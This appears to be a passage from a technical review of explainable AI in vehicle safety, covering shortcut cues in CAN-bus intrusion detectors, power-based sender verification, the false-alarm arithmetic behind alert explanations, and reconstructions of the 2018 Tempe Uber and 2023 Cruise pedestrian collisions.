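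It is also doubtful that the payload caused the original failure. Tian and Wang take the 0% detection rate as confirmation that it did, but the network had detected no attacks of any kind in vehicles it hadn't been trained on. In an earlier chapter, they report that it caught most floods with unfamiliar payloads in the vehicle it had been trained on, relying mainly on the number of messages. This suggests that the unfamiliar vehicle was at least part of the problem.

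Two further runs would help distinguish between the explanations. In the first, the engineer replaces the payloads in the test file with zeros, recalculates the features and runs the original network again. If the network still detects nothing, the non-zero payloads weren't the main obstacle. In the second, the engineer repeats the extra training with $\lambda = 0$. If F1 rises just as much, the penalty didn't cause the improvement.

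The thesis doesn't compare the penalty with a simpler repair: filling the flooding messages in the training data with random bytes. A flood works whatever its messages contain, so the labels would stay correct, and the classifier could no longer identify a flood by its payload values. The equivalent for camera images is to add white lines to some training pictures and remove them from others, which is more work and can leave visible traces that become a new cue. A gradient penalty is more attractive when nobody can edit the cue convincingly.

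### One bus as a sign of attack

In *Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Fu (2026) found a different shortcut with similar tools. The two theses share a supervisor. Fu trained a convolutional network on CAN traffic from CarDS, the electric-car dataset also used for X-SPUR. The network receives 64 messages at a time, each described by 82 numbers that indicate, among other things, which of the car's ten main CAN buses it came from.

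The network detected 76.9% of the windows that contained an attack, but the rate varied widely by attack type. It found 99.5% of the attacks that misused UDS, the protocol workshops use to diagnose and update ECUs. It found only 10.7% of the attacks in which the attacker sat between a bus and the gateway that connects it to the other buses, and could alter messages passing through.

Fu used Trustee to build a 95-node decision tree that imitates the network. The tree's first rule classifies a window as an attack if two messages with the same identifier on the same bus arrive within 3.41 milliseconds of each other, which is a sensible sign of injected messages. The next rule classifies a window as an attack if it contains any message from a bus called can9. Of 10,000 test windows, 147 fell under this second rule, and all but seven of those were UDS attacks.

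Fu checked that the network and not just the tree followed the rule by computing SHAP values separately for each group of windows. The can9 input ranked first of the 82 features in the 147 windows but 73rd in the windows with short gaps. This is stronger evidence than the tree alone, and it shows why explanations should be grouped before averaging.

Fu treats the agreement as confirmation, but nobody has yet changed the cue. The direct test would be to relabel the can9 messages in those windows as coming from another bus, change nothing else, and see whether the alarms disappear. As future work, Fu suggests removing the can9 input. If that means retraining, it would test whether a new network can detect UDS attacks without can9, which is a slightly different question.

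The shortcut matters if can9 carries little traffic in the recordings except during attacks. A mechanic's diagnostic session might then trigger a false alarm, and the classifier might miss a UDS attack through another bus. Only seven benign windows contain can9 traffic, which is too few to judge how often such false alarms would happen.

### Cues that escape the search

Fu's results also show that a simple explanation can easily hide a shortcut. A tree with only the rule about short gaps agreed with the network on 96.1% of windows, slightly more than the full tree's 95.4%, but it missed all 141 UDS windows that the network had flagged. An engineer who read only the simpler tree would not have learned about can9.

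Some cues don't stand out in any explanation. If every training picture comes from the same camera, a smudge on its lens appears in all the maps, so no group looks odd. Other cues look so reasonable that nobody questions them. Payload entropy, for example, might look reasonable to someone who doesn't know that the dataset uses the same payload every time. Searching for false cues therefore includes reading how the data were made. Tian and Wang understood their attributions only after checking how the attacks had been injected.

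Explanations can also fail on the same inputs as the classifier. On the unfamiliar vehicles, Tian and Wang's network classified every message as benign, and no change that SHAP or LIME made to the input altered that classification. Integrated gradients still produced scores, but they were the same for every file in a test set and changed with the random seed. For such failures, comparing the traffic of the two vehicles will probably reveal more than explaining the network.

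Suppressing one cue can make the network rely on another. After the repair on CAN-MIRGU, the ten most important inputs that Tian and Wang list include a different payload byte and the variation in changed bits. Both are forbidden inputs that describe the payload, and neither was listed before the repair. If an engineer forbids the white line, the detector may start relying on the kerb or the pole.

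A penalty that doesn't name any cue won't prevent this. Tian and Wang also trained the CAN-MIRGU network to concentrate its attributions on fewer features, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. For $n$ features with importance $\phi_1 \le \dots \le \phi_n$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i - n - 1)\,\phi_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i}$$

With four equally important features, $G$ is 0. If one of the four has all the importance, $G$ is 0.75, and with more features the maximum approaches 1. The training raised $G$ from 0.491 to 0.896 for floods without reducing accuracy. The printed formula adds $G$ to the loss, which would spread the importance out, so a reimplementation should subtract it. A network that relies on payload entropy alone would have a very high $G$. The penalty can therefore make a shortcut easier to notice, but it doesn't train the network to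 stop using it.

After each repair, engineers have to search for false cues again, using new explanations of the repaired classifier. They also need test data that nobody has used to choose the repair. For an intrusion detector, this could be all the data from one vehicle, with its own floods, payloads and diagnostic sessions, set aside until the end. If engineers look at the results on that vehicle and then adjust the penalty, they need data from another vehicle for the final test.

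## Using explanations while the vehicle is in operation

Suppose a monitor on a truck's CAN bus reports that a message with the engine controller's identifier didn't come from the engine controller. Either an attacker is on the bus or the monitor is wrong. Someone has to decide which, perhaps while the truck is on a motorway. An explanation helps only if it arrives in time and improves that decision.

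### Checking who sent a message

CAN messages contain no proof of which ECU sent them, so *CANOA* (Thakur, Moreno and Fischmeister, 2020) uses each ECU's power use to identify the sender. An ECU draws power in a characteristic pattern while it transmits. If a message has the engine controller's identifier but that controller's power use shows no such pattern, something else sent the message.

CANOA samples the power use of every ECU 10 million times a second. When a message starts, the software extracts a stretch as long as an average message, which on the test truck was 0.65 milliseconds, or 6,500 readings. It fades out the ends of the stretch to avoid artificial jumps, converts the readings to frequencies, and compresses the result to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of frequencies that vary most. A separate linear classifier for each sender address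 then classifies the ECU as transmitting or not.

| Claimed sender | Other ECUs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | Silent | The message is genuine |
| Silent | One is transmitting | That ECU is compromised |
| Silent | All silent | Someone has added a device to the bus |

Other detectors use the signal on the bus. *vProfile*, for example, recognises ECUs by their output voltages and reached precision and recall above 99.99% on two production vehicles. Thakur and colleagues object that an attacker can in principle imitate any feature of the signal, whereas no device can make a silent ECU draw power as if it were transmitting. However, CANOA needs a power sensor on every ECU. It also can't detect a compromised engine controller that sends false engine speeds under its own identifier, because the identifier still matches the sender.

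The classifier needs the whole stretch of power readings, so it can classify a message only after the message has ended. Its average response time on the truck was 0.8 milliseconds, which is fast enough to warn the other ECUs, but it cannot stop the message from reaching them.

The truck, a Sterling Acterra, was parked during the tests. The team recorded 30,000 messages from its engine controller and anti-lock brakes, then injected 1,000 fake engine messages from an added device. CANOA flagged all 1,000. The paper reports an average accuracy of 99.87% for the truck, the same as in an earlier laboratory test. The truck's average can't be right, because the classifier for the brakes never exceeded 98.62%, so the average could be at most 99.54% even if the other two classifiers were perfect.

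### What the false-alarm rate means

Thakur later summarised CANOA's tests on trucks and other heavy vehicles as giving a false-positive rate of 0.01%, without defining the rate. The 2020 paper reports the same figure, written as 0.0001, for the laboratory test, but its conclusion gives 0.002%. The paper doesn't define the rate either, though the context suggests it means false alarms per message.

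The laboratory test was also too small to produce a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. It used 1,000 messages, so a single false alarm would be 0.1%. Counting each of the five classifiers separately gives 4,000 decisions that should have been "silent", and one error among those would be 0.025%. The 0.01% may be an average over repeated runs. On the truck, the published share of normal messages flagged as attacks is 0.00, which after rounding could be anything below 0.5%.

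These differences matter because a bus carries so many messages. At an assumed 1,000 messages a second, a vehicle produces 3.6 million an hour. Suppose an attacker sends 100 fake messages in that hour and the detector catches them all:

| False alarms per message | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 72 | 58% |
| 0.01% | 360 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 3,600 | 2.7% |

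In an ordinary hour without an attack, every alarm is false.

The same arithmetic applies to precision figures such as vProfile's. If half the messages in a test are fake, a detector with perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% has a precision of 99.99%. On the road, with 100 fake messages among 3.6 million, the same detector's precision is 22%. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of false alarms per hour of normal driving.

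By the same calculation as for the stop-sign frames, 30,000 messages without a false alarm would support a false-alarm rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence. At 1,000 messages a second, collecting them takes 30 seconds of driving, but they should come from many drives with different temperatures, engine loads and electrical noise.

The detector could also wait for two suspicious messages in a row under the same identifier before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, 360 false alarms an hour would fall to about one every 28 hours. But errors often come in clusters, as X-SPUR's did, so the real gain will be smaller. The detector would also miss any attack that consists of a single message.

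### Explaining a false alarm

The 2020 paper left open which part of a power trace leads to CANOA's verdict. Thakur developed TiME for this question. It adapts RISE to time series by giving each moment the average score of the random pieces of the trace that contain it. The pieces are unbroken windows, because cutting out scattered readings would create jumps that the classifier has never seen. For class $c$, the score of moment $t$ is

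$$S_t = \mathbb{E}_W\big[f_c(x_W)\ \big|\ t \in W\big]$$

where $x_W$ is the part of the trace inside window $W$.

Take a trace with six moments, and let the classifier give "transmitting" a score of 0.9 if it sees the third moment and 0.1 otherwise. There are five windows of two moments each, and averaging their scores gives:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

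The peak is in the right place, but its neighbours get 0.5 although they contribute nothing. Longer windows blur the map further. If the classifier needed both the first and the last moment, no two-moment window would contain both, so every moment would get 0.1 and the map would be blank. Trying several window lengths makes sense, as with occlusion.

Thakur tested TiME on public time-series datasets and then on CANOA's power traces, comparing traces that caused false alarms with traces that caused true ones. TiME could highlight distinct moments that pushed the classifier towards the wrong ECU, though the summary gives no numbers. The result suggests that an engineer who already knows an alarm was false can use TiME to find which part of the trace caused the error. An operator has the harder task of telling whether a new alarm is false. To test whether TiME's maps help with that, someone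 would have to mix true and false alarms and count how often the maps separate them.

For the classifiers in the 2020 paper, there is also a more direct explanation. They are linear, and principal component analysis is linear too, so each classifier's score splits exactly into one contribution per frequency:

$$f = b + \sum_j \Big(\sum_{m=1}^{50} w_m V_{jm}\Big)\,(u_j - \bar{u}_j)$$

Here $u_j$ is the value of frequency $j$ in this trace and $\bar{u}_j$ is its average in the training data. $V_{jm}$ is the weight of that frequency in component $m$, $w_m$ is the classifier's weight for the component, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose a positive score means "transmitting", the score for a genuine message is −0.4, and one frequency contributes −0.7. If that frequency had been at its average, the score would have been 0.3. An engineer could then look for a source of interference at that frequency,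 such as a fan or a charger. This explanation needs no random windows or extra runs, and it refers to the frequencies the classifier uses, but it would not work for a deep network.

### From alarm to decision

An operator who watches a fleet could handle a CANOA alarm in this order:

1. Let the vehicle respond by fixed rules, such as ignoring remote commands or reducing speed. This should not wait for an explanation.
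2. Read the verdict. "Engine controller silent, entertainment unit transmitting" names a suspect, while "all ECUs silent" suggests an added device.
3. Check whether the alarm recurs, and whether the messages contain implausible values, such as an engine speed that jumps from 1,500 to 6,000 revolutions per minute in a hundredth of a second.
4. Check the power sensor. A loose probe makes a transmitting ECU look silent, and every message from that ECU then raises an alarm.
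5. Compare the explanation with those of earlier alarms from the same ECU whose causes are known.
6. Replace the highlighted part of the trace with the same part from a genuine message and rerun the classifier. If the alarm goes away, that part caused it.
7. Decide whether to stop the vehicle, call it in for inspection or close the alarm, and record the true cause once a workshop has found it.

The first four steps need no attribution and will probably be enough to resolve many alarms. An attack or interference from a fan could make the engine controller look silent, so the sixth step alone doesn't show that an alarm was false. The operator can use that step to decide where in the trace to look for the cause.

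*Multi City Field Operational Test of a Vulnerable Road User Detection System* describes a trial of pedestrian and cyclist warnings on heavy vehicles. The system could not identify which of its alarms were false, so the study proposes that future trials record whether operators confirmed each alarm.

### Whether explanations improve alarm handling

*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) states that rule-based explanations raised the rate at which analysts validated alerts from 61% to 94%, citing Mahbooba and colleagues. But Mahbooba's rule-based paper extracts if-then rules from a decision tree and compares the tree's accuracy with that of two other models. It includes no experiment with analysts and neither percentage. Another paper by Mahbooba, *Trust in Intrusion Detection Systems*,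 also compares models by accuracy, so it is an unlikely source too. Unless the original experiment is found, the figures are too poorly supported to use in a safety case.

Small experiments on ordinary computer networks have measured people's decisions. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Each alert came with an AI recommendation, explained in one of four formats: a confidence bar, two or three sentences of reasoning, a counterfactual that users could adjust with sliders, or a confidence bar with the reasoning available on request.

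| | Confidence | Reasoning | Counterfactual | Confidence and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

The difference in accuracy between the last two formats was not statistically significant. Each participant judged four alerts per format, so each percentage is based on 96 decisions. The best format produced about 16 more correct decisions than the worst. No group worked without explanations, so the study can't show that explaining an alert is better than leaving it unexplained. Rajhans, who works for a company that sells security software, calls the design guidelines preliminary because the sample was small.

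Rajhans's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust, so it rises whenever people trust the system more, whether or not they should. Calibrated trust would mean following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, but the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for wrong recommendations. Although written reasoning was the fastest format in the table, the paper reports that novices sometimes accepted it uncritically.

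*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that picks out the information relevant to an intrusion alert. Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified 65.4% of alerts correctly without help and 86.5% with one round of suggestions. Their average time per alert fell from 187 seconds to 142. The assistant alone was right 75% of the time, so people and the assistant did better together than separately. But when participants could repeatedly ask the assistant for more information, accuracy fell back to 65.4% and the time rose to 183 seconds. Each person classified four alerts per condition, so the gain from one round of suggestions amounts to 11 decisions out of 52. Still, the results suggest that an operator's screen should show a few relevant facts first and not encourage open-ended exploration.

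Other work evaluates explanations without measuring the decisions people make with them. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, used real alerts from the security centre of a university in Tallinn, a clear advantage over simulated ones. They trained a network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, and DeepLIFT gave the best explanations by their measures. One measure was agreement with five features that the centre's analysts considered important. This measures plausibility and can't show whether the analysts would handle alerts better with the explanations. *PROVEX* (2025) highlights the suspicious steps in an attack, such as a web server starting a command shell. Its claim that the explanations are helpful rests on colleagues' feedback and its own analysis.

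None of these experiments involved a vehicle. A carmaker could run a similar experiment with recorded CANOA alarms, giving one group real explanations, another random explanations and a third no explanations. The most important result would be how many true attacks each group dismissed.

### What fits into the time available

Suppose one run of a classifier takes 5 milliseconds and a gradient takes twice as long. A car at 30 metres a second, or 108 km/h, covers these distances while the software computes an explanation:

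| Explanation | Computation | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions in a linear classifier | No extra runs | Under 1 ms | Under 3 cm |
| Plain gradient | 1 gradient | 10 ms | 0.3 m |
| Replacing each of five signals once | 5 runs | 25 ms | 0.75 m |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradients | 0.2 to 3 s | 6 to 90 m |
| Thakur and Fischmeister's revised mask | 1,000 runs | 5 s | 150 m |
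| RISE | 5,000 runs | 25 s | 750 m |

A graphics processor can shorten this by running many inputs at once. If it handles 100 masks in 50 milliseconds, RISE takes 2.5 seconds. Thakur and Fischmeister's method would still take 5 seconds because it revises its mask step by step, so its runs can't happen in parallel.

At 360 false alarms an hour, explaining each with 5,000 runs takes 9,000 seconds, or 2.5 hours of computing for every hour of driving. Even a data centre could explain only some of the alarms. CANOA itself is close to its limit because checking senders, at 0.8 milliseconds a message and 1,000 messages a second, takes 80% of one processor's time.

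The car can show quantities that the classifier has already computed, such as CANOA's verdict or X-SPUR's surprisal for each field, and perhaps a gradient or the results of a handful of replacements. Methods that need hundreds or thousands of runs should run offline, as should counterfactual searches and repeated runs with different seeds. For this, the car has to save the input, the classifier's version and the scores when the alarm occurs.

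Even a fast explanation should stay out of the control loop, so that emergency braking never has to wait for it.

### Using saliency maps to predict failures

Software can read a saliency map faster than a person can, and a monitor could use the maps to notice that a driving network is about to fail. One way is to train a second network on maps from drives where the size of the first network's errors is known, so that it learns which maps come with large errors. Another way needs no recorded failures. The monitor uses an autoencoder trained on maps from ordinary driving, and raises an alarm when the autoencoder reproduces a new map badly:

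$$\lVert s - \hat{s} \rVert^2 > \tau$$

Here $s$ is the saliency map, $\hat{s}$ is the autoencoder's copy and $\tau$ is a threshold set from ordinary drives. If a lane-keeping network's maps normally highlight two lane markings but in heavy rain highlight areas scattered across the whole image, the autoencoder will probably copy them poorly.

The second design detects unfamiliar maps, which are only indirectly related to errors. A detector that has always relied on a white line to recognize stop signs will produce a familiar map even when the line causes it to wrongly report one. An unusual bridge may also produce an unfamiliar map even though the car steers correctly.

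False alarms are again the main difficulty. At 20 frames a second, a car processes 72,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises 72 false alarms an hour. If the network fails once in 100 hours, there are 7,200 false alarms for each failure. Combining frames reduces the number of false alarms, but consecutive frames look alike, so they tend to trigger false alarms together. Combining frames also delays the warning. If a monitor needs 20 suspicious frames before it raises an alarm, a car moving at 108 km/h travels 30 metres in that time.

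Before adopting such a monitor, engineers should compare it with one that applies the same autoencoder directly to the camera pictures, since heavy rain changes those too. If both monitors catch the same failures, the maps add nothing and require an extra gradient computation for each frame. Repeating the comparison with maps from a network with random weights is also worthwhile. If the monitor works equally well with those maps, it is detecting unusual pictures, and its performance doesn't depend on what the driving network has learned.

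### Drivers and passengers

A driver who has to take over has less time than an operator at a desk. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes two steps that together usually last a few seconds. The driver receives the request and takes the controls, then steers or brakes as the traffic requires. In the paper's examples, the car approaches a blind corner or mistakes the edge markings of an exit lane for those of its own lane. In the second case, a short instruction such as "Leaving the road: steer left" would help the driver more than a map of the markings the car misread.

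Atakishiyev and colleagues note that research on explanations in self-learning driving systems has mainly aimed at public trust and transparency, and they argue that explanations can also contribute to safety. Trust and safety need separate measurements, because an explanation can raise one while lowering the other.

Consider an invented study with 100 situations, 20 of which require the driver to take over.

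| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary takeovers made | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 24 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 84 |

With the explanation, drivers interfere less and make more correct decisions, and a questionnaire would probably show that they trust the car more. But they also miss eight necessary takeovers instead of four, and those are the cases in which someone may get hurt. A study of drivers therefore has to report missed and unnecessary takeovers separately. It also has to report reaction times, because a correct takeover can still come too late.

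In the field trial of pedestrian and cyclist detection on heavy vehicles, distraction and unreliability both made operators less willing to accept the warning system. A written explanation of why the truck beeped might make a false alarm more tolerable, but it could add to the distraction because the driver has to look away from the road to read it. It would be safer to show explanations after the trip or while the truck is parked.

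In a driverless taxi, an explanation can mainly influence whether passengers press the stop button and whether they ride again. A display of the vehicles and pedestrians the car has detected lets passengers compare the car's view with their own and notice, for example, if the display omits a cyclist they can see. However, passengers may wrongly assume that the display also shows why the car braked.

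### Reasons in words

Some driving models produce a sentence along with the planned path, such as "slowing for the pedestrian on the right". Atakishiyev and colleagues classify natural-language explanations as intrinsic, meaning that they come from the model's own design, as built-in attention maps do. But a model can produce the sentence without using it to decide the path. This may explain the silent failures that Priyadershi and colleagues found, where the path changed but the stated reason stayed the same.

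Engineers can test the example sentence with three changes:

- Remove the pedestrian from the frames. If the car still slows down, the pedestrian was not the reason, or at least not the only one.
- Leave the pedestrian in place and add fog at several strengths. If the path changes and the sentence does not, the sentence omits something that affected the path.
- If the model writes its reason before planning, replace the sentence with "the road is clear" and let the model continue. If the path stays the same, the sentence didn't guide the plan.

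As a control for the first change, the engineers should also remove an irrelevant object, such as a bin on the pavement, in the same way. In the third test, if the path changes, this shows only that the model can use the sentence, not that the original sentence was complete.

People easily accept fluent sentences, as Rajhans's novices did, so a car needs a safer way to word explanations while it is in operation. One option is to fill in fixed templates from measured quantities. If CANOA finds that the engine controller was not transmitting when a message labelled as coming from it was sent, the software can print "Message labelled as coming from the engine controller, which was not transmitting". That sentence can still be false, because the classifier may have misclassified the power trace, but it accurately reports the finding that raised the alarm. The message "front camera blocked" can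 likewise come directly from the test that detects a blocked lens. Templates cover only the situations someone has foreseen. In other situations, the display can report what the car is doing without giving a reason.

If a car displays generated reasons, it should save each sentence with the frames and the planned path, because the three tests require the frames as well as the sentence.

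## Reconstructing a decision after a collision

After a collision, an investigator has to explain one decision that nobody can repeat on the road. The classifier can still run again if its inputs and software have survived. The work goes in this order:

1. Secure the recorded inputs, the software version and the map before anyone restarts or updates the car.
2. Write out what the system reported at each moment, including each object's class, position and predicted path, and what the car planned to do.
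3. Rerun the same software on the same recording and check that it gives the same answers.
4. Change one thing at a time, such as part of the input or one object's position, and see which later steps change.
5. Replace the classifier's wrong output with the right one and let the rest of the system continue. If the car still hits someone, a better classifier would not have been enough.

Two collisions have official or published reports detailed enough to work through.

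### Tempe, March 2018

A Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, had Uber play back the sensor data and used it to build a timeline. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

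| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, from here on) | Standing still | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No |
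| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Fully |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions.

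Suppose lidar, which measures distance with laser light, takes two readings 0.4 seconds apart, and the second places the woman half a metre further across the road. She is moving sideways at 1.25 metres a second, and at that speed she will move another 5 metres in 4 seconds. If her class changes between the readings, the system uses only the second and can't calculate her speed from that one position.

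The timeline therefore contains two errors. Every change of class except the last caused the system to treat the moving woman as stationary. When the lidar class stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle", the system predicted that she would travel along the road instead of across it. At the last change, 1.2 seconds before impact, the system immediately assigned the "bicycle" a goal and predicted a path along the car's own lane. If the classifier had output "vehicle" throughout, the system would have kept her earlier positions but probably still predicted the wrong path.

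The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard again and gave the operator time to take over. Uber designed in this delay because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. It couldn't, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact at 39 mph.

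A rough calculation from the logged speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. From 43 mph, or 19.3 metres a second, it would have stopped in

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 9.0} \approx 21 \text{ metres}$$

Full braking at that moment might therefore barely have avoided hitting her, if the brakes had responded instantly. Immediate braking within Uber's limits would have lowered the impact speed only to 30 to 35 mph, because the braking force could not build up fast enough. The classifier's errors used up most of the available time, and the braking rules kept the car from making good use of the rest.

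The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### San Francisco, October 2023

A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published two reports it commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators and a redacted one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes.

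The taxi had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. After that, it classified her only intermittently, and it last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before it hit her itself. It began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact because it detected occupied space ahead, regardless of what the object was.

The next error came from the software that detects collisions. It uses the tracked positions of nearby objects to work out which side of the car took the impact, and then chooses how to stop. The lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, and the tracked position was wrong. The software placed her beside the car and reported a side impact.

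The taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it had to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the system did not accept the location. The taxi set off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. It finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the system took for a loss of driving ability.

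Exponent calls the wrong impact location the root cause of this second movement and the map error a contributing factor. It says that correcting either error would probably have kept the taxi still. But correcting the map would have helped only because the taxi was already in the outermost lane. In any other lane, the wrong impact location alone would have made it move.

It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided the collision completely. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, which left about 2.1 seconds to react. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the taxi had time to stop if it had responded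 at once to her presence in its lane. That is true, but it would have had to brake without any delay, because she landed there exactly 0.78 seconds before contact. The taxi had a better opportunity to react to the first collision, which its camera recorded. Almost two seconds before that collision, the system's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were already consistent with one, but the system checked only for conflicts with the taxi's own path.

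Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond defects to functional insufficiencies, the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers.

The case also shows why an investigator should secure the whole recording before explaining anything. Within minutes of the collision, Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging, and its staff drafted a statement that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact. The full 45-second video from nine cameras became available at 2:14 a.m., almost five hours after the collision, but nobody received a notification until 6:28, when the rest of the data had finished uploading. By then an engineer had already worked out from other data, at 3:45, that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath.

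### What other explanations would have added

A saliency map of the camera picture would have explained very little in Tempe. Radar and lidar determined the classes in the timeline, and the woman becomes visible in the forward camera recordings only about 2 seconds before impact. (People at the site could see considerably better than the video suggests.)

An attribution over the lidar readings might have been more useful, because the log records that the class kept changing but not why. The NTSB explains that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design didn't account for jaywalkers. This explains the wrong path better than the wrong class. According to the same report, the system could predict a crossing path for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The bicycle or her position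 on the road may have caused the misclassification. An engineer could test this by rerunning the system once without the bicycle's lidar readings and once with a crosswalk added to the map.

A counterfactual for a single moment could have misled the investigators. Suppose a search finds a small change to the lidar readings that turns "bicycle" into "pedestrian" at 2.6 seconds. Because the class would have changed again, the system would still ignore her earlier positions, and it did not assign an explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It would therefore classify her correctly but still not predict that she would cross. The useful counterfactual instead changes the system's design so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the class changes.

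In San Francisco, a saliency map might have shown why the classifier lost track of a woman tumbling through the air, but it would not have explained why the taxi then dragged her. The collision software treated every object like a pedestrian unless it was a vehicle or similarly large, so Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a factor in what the taxi did next. The decisive counterfactual is again easy to state without a generator. If the software had tracked the woman's position as in front of the car, the taxi would have made an emergency stop.

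In both cases, the logs and design documents explained more of the car's behaviour than an attribution could have. They did so without the fitted causal graph that Priyadershi and colleagues favour for incident investigation in their rubric. The design documents already showed which output fed which decision, so nobody had to estimate those links from data.

The account of what the attributions would have shown is an inference, because the published reports contain none. Both cars also had separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, which left readable results at each stage. These conclusions therefore carry over less well to a car that uses a single network from camera to planned path, which may have no log of classes or predicted paths. An investigator would then have only the pictures and the steering and braking commands, and would depend much more on changing the pictures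 and rerunning the network. Even with a modular car, the developer cannot learn from the log how to repair the classifier.

### Why a rerun may differ from the original decision

A rerun on the same recording may not give the same answer, for several reasons:

- **Rounding.** Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions matters. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add in a different order each time. The differences are usually tiny, but they can decide between two classes with nearly equal scores.
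- **Timing.** In the car, a busy processor may drop a frame or handle two sensors' readings in a different order. Uber's system gave priority to more recent detections, so a delay of a few milliseconds could in principle change which sensor determined the class.
- **Memory.** A tracker depends on what it saw before. A rerun of the San Francisco recording that starts 3 seconds before impact lacks the previous half-minute of tracking.
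- **Compression.** The car may classify raw pictures but save compressed ones.
- **The car's own movement.** If the rerun brakes earlier than the car did, the recording no longer shows what the sensors would have seen.

The investigator should therefore first repeat the rerun with the input unchanged. If all of 50 reruns reproduce the logged classes, the rate of agreement is at least 94% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the stop-sign frames. If only 30 of 50 agree, the decision was close to a boundary, and one rerun with a changed input is weak evidence. The investigator then has to repeat the rerun with the changed input as well, and compare how often the outcome changes with how often it changes when the input stays the same.

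Uber's rerun after the Tempe crash tested software from September 2018, newer than the version in the car. The new version reportedly recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. If the recognition is right, the claim that the new software would have prevented the crash is reasonable. The car was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of only about 2.7 m/s², far less than the system's limit.

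It is less clear what Uber fed into the software, because NTSB's two reports describe the simulation differently. *Vehicle Automation Report*, the factual report behind the main one, says Uber simulated the sensor data from the crash. The main report says it simulated the circumstances, including the environment and the pedestrian's known positions. If Uber replayed the real lidar readings, the result is good evidence about the new classifier. An artificial scene, however, may have produced cleaner readings that made the pedestrian easier to recognise.

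The rerun also can't show which software changes mattered, because it tested several at once. The new software kept an object's earlier positions after a change of class, considered jaywalking, and no longer suppressed braking, among other changes. Separating their effects would require reruns with one change each.

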